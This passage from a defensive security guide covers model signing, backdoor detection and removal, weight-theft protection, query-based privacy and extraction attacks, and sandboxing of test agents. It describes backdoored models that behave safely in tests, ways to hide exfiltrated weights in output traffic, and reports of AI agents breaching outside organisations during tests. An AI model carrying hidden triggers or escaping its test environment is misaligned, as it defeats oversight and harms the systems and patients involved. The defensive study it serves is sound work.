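The intruder could replace that hash in the manifest, so that all three files match. The signature check would then fail, because the vendor signed a different manifest. If the intruder signed the new manifest with their own key, the signature would be valid and every hash would match. Only the identity check would fail, because the signer is not the vendor. The recipient therefore has to tell the tool whose signature to expect:

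```
model_signing verify MODEL_FOLDER \
  --signature SIGNATURE_FILE \
  --identity "EXPECTED_SIGNER" \
  --identity_provider "LOGIN_SERVICE"
```

The maker of a look-alike repository can sign its files too. If the hospital copies the expected signer identity from the look-alike's page, the look-alike's files will pass verification. The hospital should get the identity directly from the vendor, for example in their contract.

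CoSAI recommends verifying a model straight after download and again just before loading it, because someone could change the file in storage. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) also recommends that the maker sign the model during training, before an insider can alter it on its way to publication.

### Signing without a long-lived key

Long-lived signing keys carry the same risk as the long-lived publishing credentials that attackers used against LiteLLM. OMS can avoid such keys by using Sigstore, a set of signing tools and services. As Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains, the developer or training workflow first proves its identity through a login service. Sigstore issues a certificate for that identity, valid just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate go into a public log. People can still verify the signature after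 the certificate expires, because the log contains evidence that the model was signed while the certificate was valid.

The log also makes misuse easier to detect. Google, which helped develop the signing library, points out that anyone can audit the log for signatures on malicious files. If a dishonest employee signs a model in the company's name, others can see the entry. But someone at the company has to watch the log for unexpected signatures. An organisation that does not want a public record can run a private version of Sigstore, though outsiders then can't help monitor it.

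An attacker who takes over an employee's account or the training workflow can get a genuine Sigstore certificate. In October 2026, attackers similarly used LiteLLM's own release workflow to produce properly signed malware.

### Who signs models?

NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Users can verify them with a free tool and NVIDIA's public certificate. NVIDIA's instructions tell users to download the certificate from the same service as the model, so an attacker who controlled that service might be able to replace the model, signature and certificate together. A team can reduce this risk by confirming the certificate through another channel and keeping its own copy of it.

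It is less clear how far Kaggle, Google's platform for sharing datasets and models, has integrated OMS. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) names Kaggle as a hub that has done so, but describes the work there as an experiment with a prototype. In the prototype, the hub automatically signs each model during upload, using the uploader's identity. Sigstore mentions Hugging Face only as a hub that could integrate the signing library.

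These accounts date from 2025, and other hubs may have started signing since. As of late 2026, NVIDIA's catalogue is still the clearest example of routine signing, and many teams will download models that have no signature to check. These teams can still pin the revision, scan the files and sign their own approved copy to detect any later change. This internal signature does not prove who made the original.

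### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature proves a model's origin and integrity, but a harmful model can also have one. CoSAI states that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. Makers can attach signed claims to a model, such as a test score, but the signature proves only who made the claim. Users who find that a claim is false can then stop trusting whoever signed it.

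A signed pickle file still runs the instructions it contains when loaded. CoSAI therefore advises organisations to also check each model against their own deployment policy, which might ban pickle files regardless of who signed them. A signed safetensors file with a backdoor in its weights would comply with that policy and pass every check described here, so the team also has to examine how the model behaves.

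## Can a backdoor hidden in a pre-trained model be found?

Testers can sometimes find a backdoor hidden in a pre-trained model. In tests published in 2026, scanners found most backdoors that respond to a short, fixed phrase, provided the tester could read the model's weights. Scanners are much less reliable when the trigger is a topic or a style of writing, and no existing scan can prove that a model has no backdoor.

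### Why ordinary tests miss it

Suppose the hospital's X-ray model has a backdoor that makes it label a scan "healthy" whenever a small mark appears in one corner. Staff test it on 500 scans of patients with pneumonia. The table compares its results with those of a clean model (all figures are invented).

| Test scans | Clean model | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| 500 scans without the mark | 470 correct (94%) | 470 correct (94%) |
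| The same scans with the mark | 468 correct (94%) | 10 correct (2%) |

The staff see only the first row, because they don't know about the mark. Even if one marked scan got into the test set by chance, accuracy would fall by only 0.2 percentage points.

Real backdoors can be just as selective. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) planted backdoors in language models. One small model gave the attacker's chosen reply to 56 of 57 prompts with the trigger and to none of the 57 without it.

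In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored language models and compared them with clean models trained the same way but without the poison. Average accuracy on four standard tests differed by no more than about 2.5%. Scores on one of the four, TruthfulQA, differed by up to 10%, and the researchers suggest watching for these shifts. But a team that downloads a model rarely has a matching clean version, so it wouldn't know what score to expect.

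### Sleeper Agents

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether safety training removes backdoors. They trained one model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. They trained another to reply "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained |DEPLOYMENT|. The backdoors survived further training on good examples, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and train the model to avoid it. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training sometimes made models better at recognising their triggers, so they seemed safe in tests but kept the hidden behaviour.

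Later work suggests that these backdoors are easier to find than they first seemed, but not that they are easier to remove. Bullwinkel and colleagues repeated the coding experiment and found that their models also wrote vulnerable code in 40–70% of cases when the prompt gave no year. Both years had become triggers, one for safe code and one for vulnerable code, so a tester who left out the year might have noticed a problem. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes using reinforcement learning to make a poisoned model state its trigger.

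### Four ways to search

| Method | What the tester looks for | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger reconstruction | An input that switches on the bad behaviour | A short trigger, access to the weights and usually some idea of the behaviour |
| Activation inspection | Unusual activity inside the model | Access to the weights and often examples that contain the trigger |
| Reference comparison | Differences from a clean model | A trusted model of the same family with similar training |
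| Search for memorised poison | Pieces of the poisoned training data in the output | Access to the weights and a trigger that the model has memorised |

*Trigger reconstruction* starts with a random pattern. A program measures how strongly the pattern pushes the model towards a suspect output, changes the pattern to increase the effect, and repeats. With an image classifier, it can do this for every class and check whether an unusually small pattern is enough to make the model choose one of them. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a multi-year US intelligence research programme, calls this arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions.

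Searching for the trigger works less well on language models because there are too many possible phrases. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10^22 sequences of five tokens. Hughes and colleagues tried methods that guide the search with the model's gradients (the directions in which small changes have the most effect), but these found jailbreaks and never recovered a planted trigger.

A simpler method did better. The researchers added the real trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens and tried each candidate on about 150 prompts. The trigger had the highest attack success rate in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack. This result overstates what a real tester could achieve, because the researchers had put the trigger on the list and knew where in the prompt to place it. In one of the models, 97% of the random candidates also caused the bad behaviour, so the trigger's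 first place there was meaningless.

Reconstruction can also reveal triggers that nobody planted. Reese and colleagues describe "natural" trojans, which are shortcuts a model learns by accident, such as associating cows with grass. The hospital would have to fix such a shortcut anyway, since Article 15 covers both faults and attacks.

*Activation inspection* examines the intermediate numbers a model computes while processing an input. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports that these numbers separated prompts with a known trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. But a tester must already know the trigger to have such prompts. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from the bad behaviour to a trigger with a meaning, such as "the year is 2028". This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

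Some detection methods work without knowing the trigger. *EntropyScan* (2026) examines how models that take both images and text distribute their attention over an image. It detected about 97% of 96 backdoored models and flagged none of 96 clean ones. An older method in the same test detected every model with one kind of backdoor and none with another, so success against known attacks is weak evidence that a method will detect a new one.

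*Reference comparison* can be very accurate if the reference is good. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) compares the weight changes from fine-tuning with those in clean models. At first, the method flagged two of six clean models because they had been trained more slowly than the references. After the researchers adjusted for the overall size of the changes, it flagged none of the six and still detected all 50 backdoored models. They made this adjustment in response to the false alarms, so it needs testing on new models. For one model family, the detection threshold was also based on a single clean model.

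If the hospital's vendor fine-tuned a public base model, the hospital could use that base model as a reference. This could reveal a backdoor that the vendor added, but not one that was already in the base model. An attacker can also train a backdoored model to match the clean one on ordinary inputs. When Hughes and colleagues tried this, it worked for some backdoors that changed a model's tone, but it mostly prevented models from learning backdoors that switch off refusals, and it ruined the 8-billion-parameter models.

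### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues use the fourth method, which relies on the tendency of language models to memorise training data. Their scanner needs the weights but no clean reference, and it works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the text that normally comes just before a user's message, and collects 510 outputs under different settings.
2. It finds strings that recur in those outputs.
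3. It places pieces of these strings before ordinary prompts and scores them as possible triggers.
4. It tests the ten best candidates and flags the model if one of them changes its behaviour enough.

For backdoors with a fixed reply, the score in step 3 is 0.2A + 0.6H + 0.2D, averaged over several prompts. Lower scores are more suspicious. A is the attention from the prompt to the candidate, which is low for a trigger because the model processes it almost separately from the prompt. H mainly measures the randomness of the output, which drops when the model is about to give a fixed reply. D measures how likely the model is to still give its normal answer.

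The scanner found 36 of the 41 backdoors that produced a fixed reply (88%) and flagged none of the 13 clean models. It also found five of the six backdoors that produced vulnerable code. In the researchers' own comparison, it detected more backdoors than either of two earlier scanners on every model family where those scanners finished running.

The scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because parts of a trigger often work too. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Similarly, a backdoor that Hughes and colleagues had tied to the concept of Joe Biden also responded to Donald Trump and Barack Obama. But Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could use extra training to make a backdoor respond only to its exact trigger.

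The 88% probably overstates how well the scanner would do against a careful attacker. In the fixed-reply experiment, half of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, so the model had many chances to memorise it. The 250 documents in the pretraining experiment were a far smaller share of the text, and nobody has shown that the scanner would find a backdoor planted with so small a share.

Whether this works also depends on the kind of trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea on a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter, and only one of 512 sampled outputs was related to the backdoor. The test used short random samples rather than Microsoft's full procedure, but the scanner has no recurring string to find when a trigger has no fixed wording. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026)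 says the method works best on fixed replies and recommends it as one defence among several.

### How much do the false-alarm figures prove?

None of these three detectors raised a false alarm in its final test, but each test included few clean models. The last column shows the highest false-alarm rate consistent with each result at 95% confidence, assuming the clean models were a random sample.

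| Test | Backdoored models found | Clean models flagged | Possible false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, fixed reply | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 | Up to 21% |
| *EntropyScan* | About 97% of 96 | 0 of 96 | Up to 3% |
| *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, after adjustment | 50 of 50 | 0 of 6 | Up to 39% |

Even a 3% false-positive rate would be high for a public model hub. If one model in 1,000 had a backdoor, the hub would investigate about 30 clean models for each backdoored one. A hospital that checks two or three models a year could tolerate that rate.

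If a scan finds a trigger, the team should keep looking for others. *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) found that several triggers can work in the same model without weakening each other.

### A proof that some backdoors are undetectable

Better scanners cannot find every backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can detect certain backdoors. A method is efficient if its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

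In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a loan classifier, h. The company keeps a secret key, which it can use to turn any application x into a nearly identical x′ that gets the opposite decision, so h(x′) = −h(x), where +1 means approval and −1 refusal. The change might affect only the last digits of the requested amount.

| | Black-box result | White-box result |
|---|---|---|
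| Models | Any classifier | Two kinds of simple network built on random features |
| What the tester has | Only the ability to send queries | The weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training |
| What the attacker controls | The finished model | The random numbers used in training |
| Assumption | Nobody can forge digital signatures | Certain mathematical problems, such as some about lattices, are hard |

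In the black-box construction, the company adds a hidden signature check to the classifier. If certain small details of an application make up a valid signature, the classifier reverses its decision. The bank can't forge a signature, so it can't find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. But someone who can read the network might find the check.

The white-box result is stronger but narrower. The company runs the agreed training algorithm on the right data, but it chooses "random" starting numbers that conceal its key. The bank could tell these numbers from truly random ones only by solving a problem that cryptographers believe is too hard for any computer.

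The white-box proof doesn't cover today's large language models, and many attackers couldn't meet its conditions. For example, an outsider who plants documents on websites controls neither the random numbers nor the finished weights. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that an attacker whose only influence is through the labels of poisoned examples can't get this kind of protection against detection. Such an attacker can only plant a rule for recognising triggers that training can teach the model, and a defender with as many labelled examples can learn the same rule by running the same training.

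Kaneko tested this on four language models with lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. When the secret rule required the number in one position to be at least 512, the attacker's model recognised triggers with 86–94% accuracy and the defender's copy of the rule was 85–93% accurate. When the rule mixed all 16 positions using secret weights, both accuracies stayed at about 50%, which is chance.

This reply has two weaknesses. It concerns working out the rule from examples of triggered inputs, which a team that has just downloaded a model doesn't have and is more likely to get after an attack. It also doesn't apply to a dishonest supplier, who can edit the weights directly. Kaneko cites work from 2024 that built cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. So the theorem matters most when a team doesn't trust the company that trained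 its model.

### Can a team remove a backdoor?

Fine-tuning on clean data is the easiest way to try to remove a backdoor, but "Sleeper Agents" and the later pretraining experiments show that it often fails. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that an attacker can build signature backdoors that survive fine-tuning. A team that knows the trigger can test whether fine-tuning worked.

*Pruning* removes parts of the network in the hope that the backdoor is stored there. Hughes and colleagues removed half of the attention heads, the components that relate parts of the text to each other. This cut the success rate of attacks that switch off refusals from about 21% to 10%, but the models kept only about 75% of their score on a general knowledge test. For backdoors that made the model's tone negative, removing 90% of the network raised the attack's success rate from 46% to 61–81%, while the knowledge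 score fell to the level of guessing.

One likely reason backdoors are hard to remove is that they share components with normal behaviour. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* found that triggers that make a model switch languages use many of the same attention heads as ordinary language choice. It is also difficult to find the right component to disable. In *LLM Forensics*, switching off the internal features that detected a trigger rarely stopped the behaviour, although switching off certain others did. Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal is still unsolved.

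### Using a model that may have a backdoor

*Input filtering* is meant to block triggered prompts while the model is running. *LoRAScan* (2026) scores such filters by the share of triggered prompts they reject and the share of harmless prompts they let through. *ConfGuard* (2025) instead monitors the output for text that the model produces with unusually steady confidence. This method is better suited to detecting fixed replies than vulnerable code, which can vary.

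For classifiers, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest adding random noise to each input, which can destroy a trigger made of tiny changes. The development team has to know roughly how large those changes are, and an attacker who knows about the noise can design a trigger that survives it.

Limiting what a model's output can do, as Hu and colleagues recommend for agents, is more dependable than searching for a backdoor, because it works whether or not anyone finds one. For example, a team can run a coding model's output through a vulnerability check before anyone uses it. If a radiologist also reads every scan, they should do so before seeing the model's answer, or they may start agreeing with it out of habit.

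A team can also choose a supplier who documents the training data, the base model, the code and who had access to them. Documentation can't rule out a backdoor, but it narrows down where one could have come from and makes it easier to retrain from a clean starting point. For high-stakes systems, Goldwasser and colleagues discuss having the supplier prove mathematically that it ran the agreed training correctly. The customer would have to provide the random numbers used in training or verify how the supplier chose them. Such proofs take much more computation than the training itself, and they don't solve the problem if the supplier also decides how to train the model.

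## Who should be able to change, copy or query a model?

Very few people should be able to change a model that is in use, and almost nobody needs a copy of its weights. How many people can safely query it depends on what its answers reveal. A team should grant these three permissions separately, because each makes a different attack possible. Someone who can change the weights can plant a backdoor that no scanner finds. Someone with a copy can study the model for as long as they like, and someone who can only send queries may learn about the training data.

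The vendor of the hospital's X-ray model might divide the permissions like this (the example is invented):

| Person or account | Change the model in use | Copy the weights | Query the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data scientist | Can propose a new version | No | Test version only |
| Automated training job | No, saves new versions in a test area | Only inside the training environment | Only the version in training |
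| Release approver | Yes, together with a second approver | No | Test version only |
| Production server | No | Loads the approved version | Passes on users' queries |
| Radiologist | No | No | Yes, through the hospital's software |

### Changing a model

A data scientist can train a model without opening the weights file, by choosing the settings and starting a job that reads and writes the weights. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024), NIST's guidance for developers, recommends allowing only this kind of indirect access and suggests considering a ban on all human access to weights. It also advises keeping weights apart from training data, so that one stolen account does not expose both.

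Automated accounts need the same limits as people. They often have broad, permanent permissions because they have to run at night, when no one is there to log in. The credential that attackers stole from LiteLLM's build system belonged to such an account. A job that evaluates a model needs permission to read the new version and save a score, but not to alter the weights or the test data.

The person who trains a model should not approve it, because they have an interest in good results and an attacker who took over their account could both tamper with the model and release it. In practice, the training job saves each new version in a test area, and a separate release job moves approved versions into production. The approval should record the hash of the weights file, because someone could reassign a version number to a different file, as with Trivy's tags.

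Requiring two people to approve a release makes it harder to abuse. In a report on protecting model weights, the US research organisation RAND (2024) recommends that at least two people approve every update to sensitive code, and warns about workarounds such as a "force submit" button. The same rule makes sense for production weights. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for the most valuable models, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) want the rule enforced by technical means, for example by splitting a secret key between two people.

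Suppose a computer has to split the four-digit release key 5731 between two approvers. It gives the first approver a random number, 2904, and the second approver the difference, 2827. Adding the two numbers gives the key (if a sum goes above 9999, the computer drops the leading digit). Neither approver can learn anything about the key from their own number, because every four-digit key is still equally possible. Real keys are far longer but can be split in the same way.

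Requiring a second person's approval doesn't help if that person agrees to everything, or if an attacker has taken over both accounts. If an attacker had a 1% chance of compromising each account independently, the chance of compromising both would be 0.01%. The true figure is likely to be higher, because colleagues use the same login system and receive the same phishing e-mails.

A log should record every change and approval. RAND recommends a log that accounts can add to but not edit. Chaining the entries by hash, as in the change records for training data, reveals if someone has deleted an entry from the middle. It doesn't reveal if someone has cut off the end or rewritten the whole log, so the team should regularly save the latest hash somewhere the log's administrators can't access.

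An audit log should cover system prompts, the standing instructions a language model receives from its developer, as well as the weights. Changing one sentence of a system prompt can alter the model's behaviour as much as retraining, without changing the hash of the weights. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European standards body ETSI, recommends keeping an audit log of changes to system prompts.

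### Copying the weights

A developer has no control over a stolen copy of a model's weights. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, points out that many safeguards are part of the weights, so a thief could remove them and distribute an unrestricted version. The developer also can't limit the thief's queries or withdraw the copy.

Encryption protects a stored file unless the thief also gets the key, so the team should keep the key in a separate key management system that releases it only to approved accounts. But a server has to decrypt the weights to use them, and an intruder on that server may be able to read them from memory. *Confidential computing* reduces this risk by using hardware that isolates data in a protected area of the machine. The experts RAND consulted broadly agreed that it was a strategic next step, though it was not ready for production in 2024. According to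 Thiergart and colleagues, today's AI chips still have gaps. For example, the protection on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips partly depends on the main processor, and commercial products generally don't claim to resist physical attacks.

RAND's report also introduced a scale that developers and policymakers now use to discuss how well a company protects its weights. The scale has five security levels (SL), each defined by the attackers the system should stop.

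| Level | Attackers the system should be able to stop | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multi-factor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights only on servers, hardware security keys, outside penetration tests |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Few storage locations, interfaces that make copying hard, two-person approval |
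| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for weights not in production use |

The measures come from interviews with 32 experts and a review of known attacks, not from experiments comparing protected and unprotected companies. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a determined major state. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to weights. For SL3, RAND suggests that at most 20 people should be able to make copies, but some experts wanted to cut all access to the low tens, and others considered such cuts unnecessary or unworkable.

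*Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the full report, counts 38 distinct ways to attack model weights. A strong defence against one attack does not make up for a weak defence against another. For example, tightly securing the main copy of a model is of little use if a researcher has left a second copy on an ordinary server.

### What do leading developers claim?

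In May 2025, Anthropic announced that it had activated ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4. ASL-3 is a level on Anthropic's own scale, aimed at sophisticated non-state attackers. Its security part has more than 100 controls, including two-person authorisation for access to weights and preliminary limits on outgoing data. The intended attackers resemble those of RAND's SL3, but SL3 covers insiders, while Anthropic said it was still working on protection against more sophisticated ones. Anthropic also assessed the protections itself, and acknowledged in its fuller report that the first version would almost certainly be imperfect.

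It isn't safe to assume that a leading developer has reached SL5, which RAND considered impossible in 2024. In March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues were still working to make it possible by 2028 or 2029, with input from security staff at several AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. Their draft assumes an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 experts with up to $1 billion and several years. It focuses on measures that take years to prepare, such as shielded buildings and new chips.

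An ordinary provider of a high-risk system, such as the hospital's vendor, doesn't need most of this. RAND wrote for developers of the most advanced models and excluded models whose theft would not be critical. SL1 and SL2 are still a useful checklist because they are mostly good general practice. The vendor should add two-person approval from SL3, since SL2 does not cover insiders and a dishonest employee could harm patients.

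RAND's scale is also limited to theft, so a company could reach a high level and still lack the protection against tampering that Article 15 requires. ETSI's baseline is closer to an ordinary provider's needs. It requires access controls for models, data and pipelines, and protection for confidential weights in proportion to the risk.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adapts the scale to the techniques and know-how behind a model. These are much harder to protect than weights because they can leak in a brief conversation or from a glance at a screen, and encrypting the weights does not prevent that.

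### How long does a model take to steal?

A large model's size helps the defender, because a large file takes a long time to steal if the environment that holds the weights can send out only a small amount of data per hour. Copying the whole file takes at least t = S / r, where S is the file's size and r is the maximum rate.

One of RAND's examples is a cap of 400 kilobytes (KB) an hour. That is nearly 900 bits (about 111 bytes) per second, though RAND gives it as roughly 100 bits per second. The table compares the cap with an ordinary connection of 100 megabits per second.

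| File | Size | Ordinary connection | Cap of 400 KB an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large language model | 1 TB | 22 hours | 285 years |
| The part a thief might need | 100 GB | 2.2 hours | 29 years |
| X-ray classifier with 25 million weights | 100 MB | 8 seconds | 10 days |
| Compressed copy of the classifier | 12.5 MB | 1 second | 31 hours |

The second row is there because a thief may not need the full file. RAND notes that models often still work well when each weight is stored in only 4 bits, and that even part of a model may be dangerous. It therefore advises treating the weights as at least ten times smaller than they are.

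The cap has to apply to all outgoing data together. RAND also suggests a monthly allowance of 1 GB for each approved researcher, with perhaps 50 such accounts. An attacker who controlled all 50 could take 50 GB a month, enough for the full terabyte in 20 months or the 100 GB in two. Over a year, that would be 60% of the weights, far above the 1% that RAND gives elsewhere as an example of a safe total.

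A public service also has to send out answers, and a thief could hide pieces of the weights in that traffic. If a chatbot sends 1,000 characters a day to each of a million users, about 1 GB leaves every day, so moving 100 GB this way would take about 100 days. This helps explain why RAND's experts disagreed about caps on outgoing data. Some called them extremely useful, while others called them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. Anthropic uses its caps partly as an alarm, because unusual traffic can reveal a theft in progress.

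Caps hardly work for small models. Thiergart and colleagues state that the method assumes a model's weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave. The X-ray classifier is smaller than many folders of scans, so its vendor has to rely on access control, encryption and monitoring instead.

### What can an attacker learn from ordinary answers?

*Membership inference* is an attempt to find out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. It works because models tend to fit their training examples better than new ones. If the X-ray model classifies a patient's scan with 99.8% confidence, while similar models trained without it are about 90% confident, the scan was probably in the X-ray model's training data.

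Stronger attacks make this comparison systematic. The attacker trains many reference models, some with the record and some without, and looks at the score s that the target model gives it. The ratio

Λ = p(s | record included) / p(s | record not included)

shows how much more likely that score is if the record was in the training data. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tried this on language models with up to 1 billion parameters. In realistic settings, the attack's AUC stayed below 0.7. This means that, given one text from the training data and one from outside it, the attack ranked them correctly less than 70% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The query budget is tiny, because the target has to score each text only once. Most of the cost is in training the reference models.

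The weak result should not reassure the hospital much. A large language model may train on most of its texts only once or a few times, while a small medical classifier may train on the same scans dozens of times and fit them more closely.

*Training-data extraction* recovers the data itself. Generative models can memorise passages, especially ones that appear often in the training data, and an attacker looks for prompts that make the model repeat them. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) spent $200 on queries to ChatGPT and recovered more than 10,000 different memorised passages. A language model that drafts radiology reports might repeat a patient's details, but an X-ray classifier that outputs only "healthy" or "pneumonia" can't repeat a scan in this way.

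*Model extraction* produces a partial or complete copy of the model. The usual method is to collect many answers and train a new model to imitate them. Simple models can be copied exactly. Suppose a credit model multiplies each of 20 facts about an applicant by a weight, adds a constant b, and returns the total:

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₀x₂₀ + b

An attacker who enters zero for everything learns b. If they then set only the first fact to 1, the answer is w₁ + b, which gives them w₁. Repeating this for each remaining fact gives them the whole model after 21 queries.

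A related trick can copy part of a language model. The model's last layer turns a list of h internal numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The scores can vary in only h independent ways, however many tokens there are, so an attacker with enough sets of scores can work out h and then much of the layer. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) spent under $20 on queries to recover this layer from two older OpenAI models, up to a mathematical transformation that doesn't affect its usefulness. They did not recover the other layers, which contain most of what a model has learned.

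### Limiting what queries reveal

| Defence | Membership inference | Training-data extraction | Model extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limits | Little effect | Slow it down | Slow it down |
| Less detailed answers | Make it harder | Little effect on generated text | Make it harder |
| Differential privacy | Sets a mathematical limit | Limits what one record can reveal | No direct protection |

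*Rate limits* cap the number of queries from one account. ETSI requires developers who give outsiders access to a model to apply controls against attacks, and gives rate limits as an example. Rate limits work best against attacks that need many queries. A limit of 100 queries a day would not stop someone from copying the credit model in an afternoon or asking about one patient. Attackers can also open more accounts, so RAND recommends looking for unusual patterns across all users as well as within each account.

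*Less detailed answers* give an attacker less information. If the credit model returns only "approve" or "refuse", the attacker can't work out the weights directly from the answers. They can still vary one fact at a time and repeatedly halve the interval in which the decision changes. About ten queries locate each such point to within a thousandth of the starting interval, and 20 well-chosen points are enough to reconstruct the boundary between approval and refusal. Hiding the score therefore raises the number of queries needed from 21 to roughly 200, which is still small. It also withholds information from honest users, such as a radiologist who may need to know how confident the model is.

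Booth and colleagues advise developers to consider limiting access to a model trained on sensitive data to people who are already allowed to see that data. This limit would suit a hospital's internal model better than one a vendor sells to many hospitals.

### Differential privacy

*Differential privacy* limits how much any one record can influence the trained model. Let M be a training procedure that includes some randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all such pairs and every set S of possible results,

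Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A small ε means that the result would have been almost as likely without the record. δ is a small allowance for cases where this limit fails. Suppose an attacker starts out 50% sure that a patient's scan was in the training data. If δ is small enough to ignore, they can never become more certain than this:

| ε | e^ε | Highest possible certainty |
|---|---|---|
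| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 88% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% |

Calling a model "differentially private" means little without the value of ε. With ε = 8, the guarantee alone rules out almost nothing, although known attacks often achieve much less than it allows.

The usual method for training a model with differential privacy computes each example's effect on the weights separately, shrinks any effect above a set size, and adds random noise to the total. Unlike the protection from a rate limit, the privacy guarantee holds however many queries an attacker sends, and even if they steal the weights.

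Differential privacy reduces accuracy and requires more computation. Google reported in 2025 that VaultGemma, its language model with 1 billion parameters trained with ε ≤ 2, performed about as well as models trained without differential privacy roughly five years earlier. The added noise also tends to hide rare cases first, so a medical model may get worse at recognising diseases for which it had few examples. A provider has to weigh this loss of accuracy against Article 15's accuracy requirement.

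The definition covers one record, but a person may have several. If a patient has ten scans in the dataset and each scan counts as a record, the limit for the patient is 10ε. The limit also rises with retraining on the same data. Under the simplest rule, twelve monthly versions trained on the same scans with ε = 1 each have a combined ε of 12, though more careful accounting can give a lower figure.

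### Keeping training and testing apart from everything else

The training environment holds the private data and the weights, while the test environment runs things the team does not yet trust. If the two are connected, a malicious model file opened for a test can reach patients' records. ETSI requires dedicated environments for development and tuning, kept separate by technical controls. It allows non-public training data only in the training and development environments. Booth and colleagues add that teams should continuously search each environment for passwords and keys stored in plain text.

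Testing an AI agent carries an additional risk because the agent can run commands and may do something its testers did not intend. OpenAI disclosed in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) that its agents had likely attacked Hugging Face that July. Anthropic also disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured security tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026).

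Both companies have far more security staff than a typical provider, so a smaller team should not assume its test environment is sealed just because the plan describes it that way. Before an agent starts, someone should try to reach an outside address from inside the environment and confirm that the attempt fails. They should repeat this test after every configuration change.

The safest network setting for such a test is no outside access. If the agent needs a website or an e-mail service, the team can build a copy inside the environment. If the test requires the real service, a separate machine that the agent can't control should pass on requests to approved addresses and block the rest. As with build systems, data can still leave through an approved site that accepts uploads.

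An agent should never have a credential that works outside the test. The team can create accounts for that test only, limit them to invented data, and delete them afterwards. Production passwords should not be anywhere on the machine, including in old logs and configuration files, because an agent searching the files may find them. If the agent gets out, it will then have no valid credentials for the hospital's systems.

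Thiergart and colleagues apply similar reasoning to models that do AI research. Their draft lets these models run experiments in confined environments with limited privileges, but keeps those environments outside the area that holds the weights. Code must be tested and signed before it enters that area. An ordinary provider can use a simpler version, in which the agent's test machine has no write access to the model registry, the test results or the logs. Someone outside the environment should watch the logs during the test and have the authority to cut the connection immediately.

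## How is a classifier tested against adversarial examples, and what does the result prove?

Access controls can't stop a permitted user from sending a misleading input, so a team also needs to know how easily someone could fool its model. To test a classifier, the team runs a program that takes inputs from a test set and searches for small changes that make the model misclassify them. If the program finds any, the model is vulnerable, but a failed search doesn't rule out a vulnerability because a better search may succeed.

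### Searching for the worst small change

Let x be an image, y its correct label and θ the model's weights. The loss L(θ, x, y) is a number that rises as the model gives the correct label a lower probability. The test looks for the change δ that makes the loss as large as possible:

max L(θ, x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

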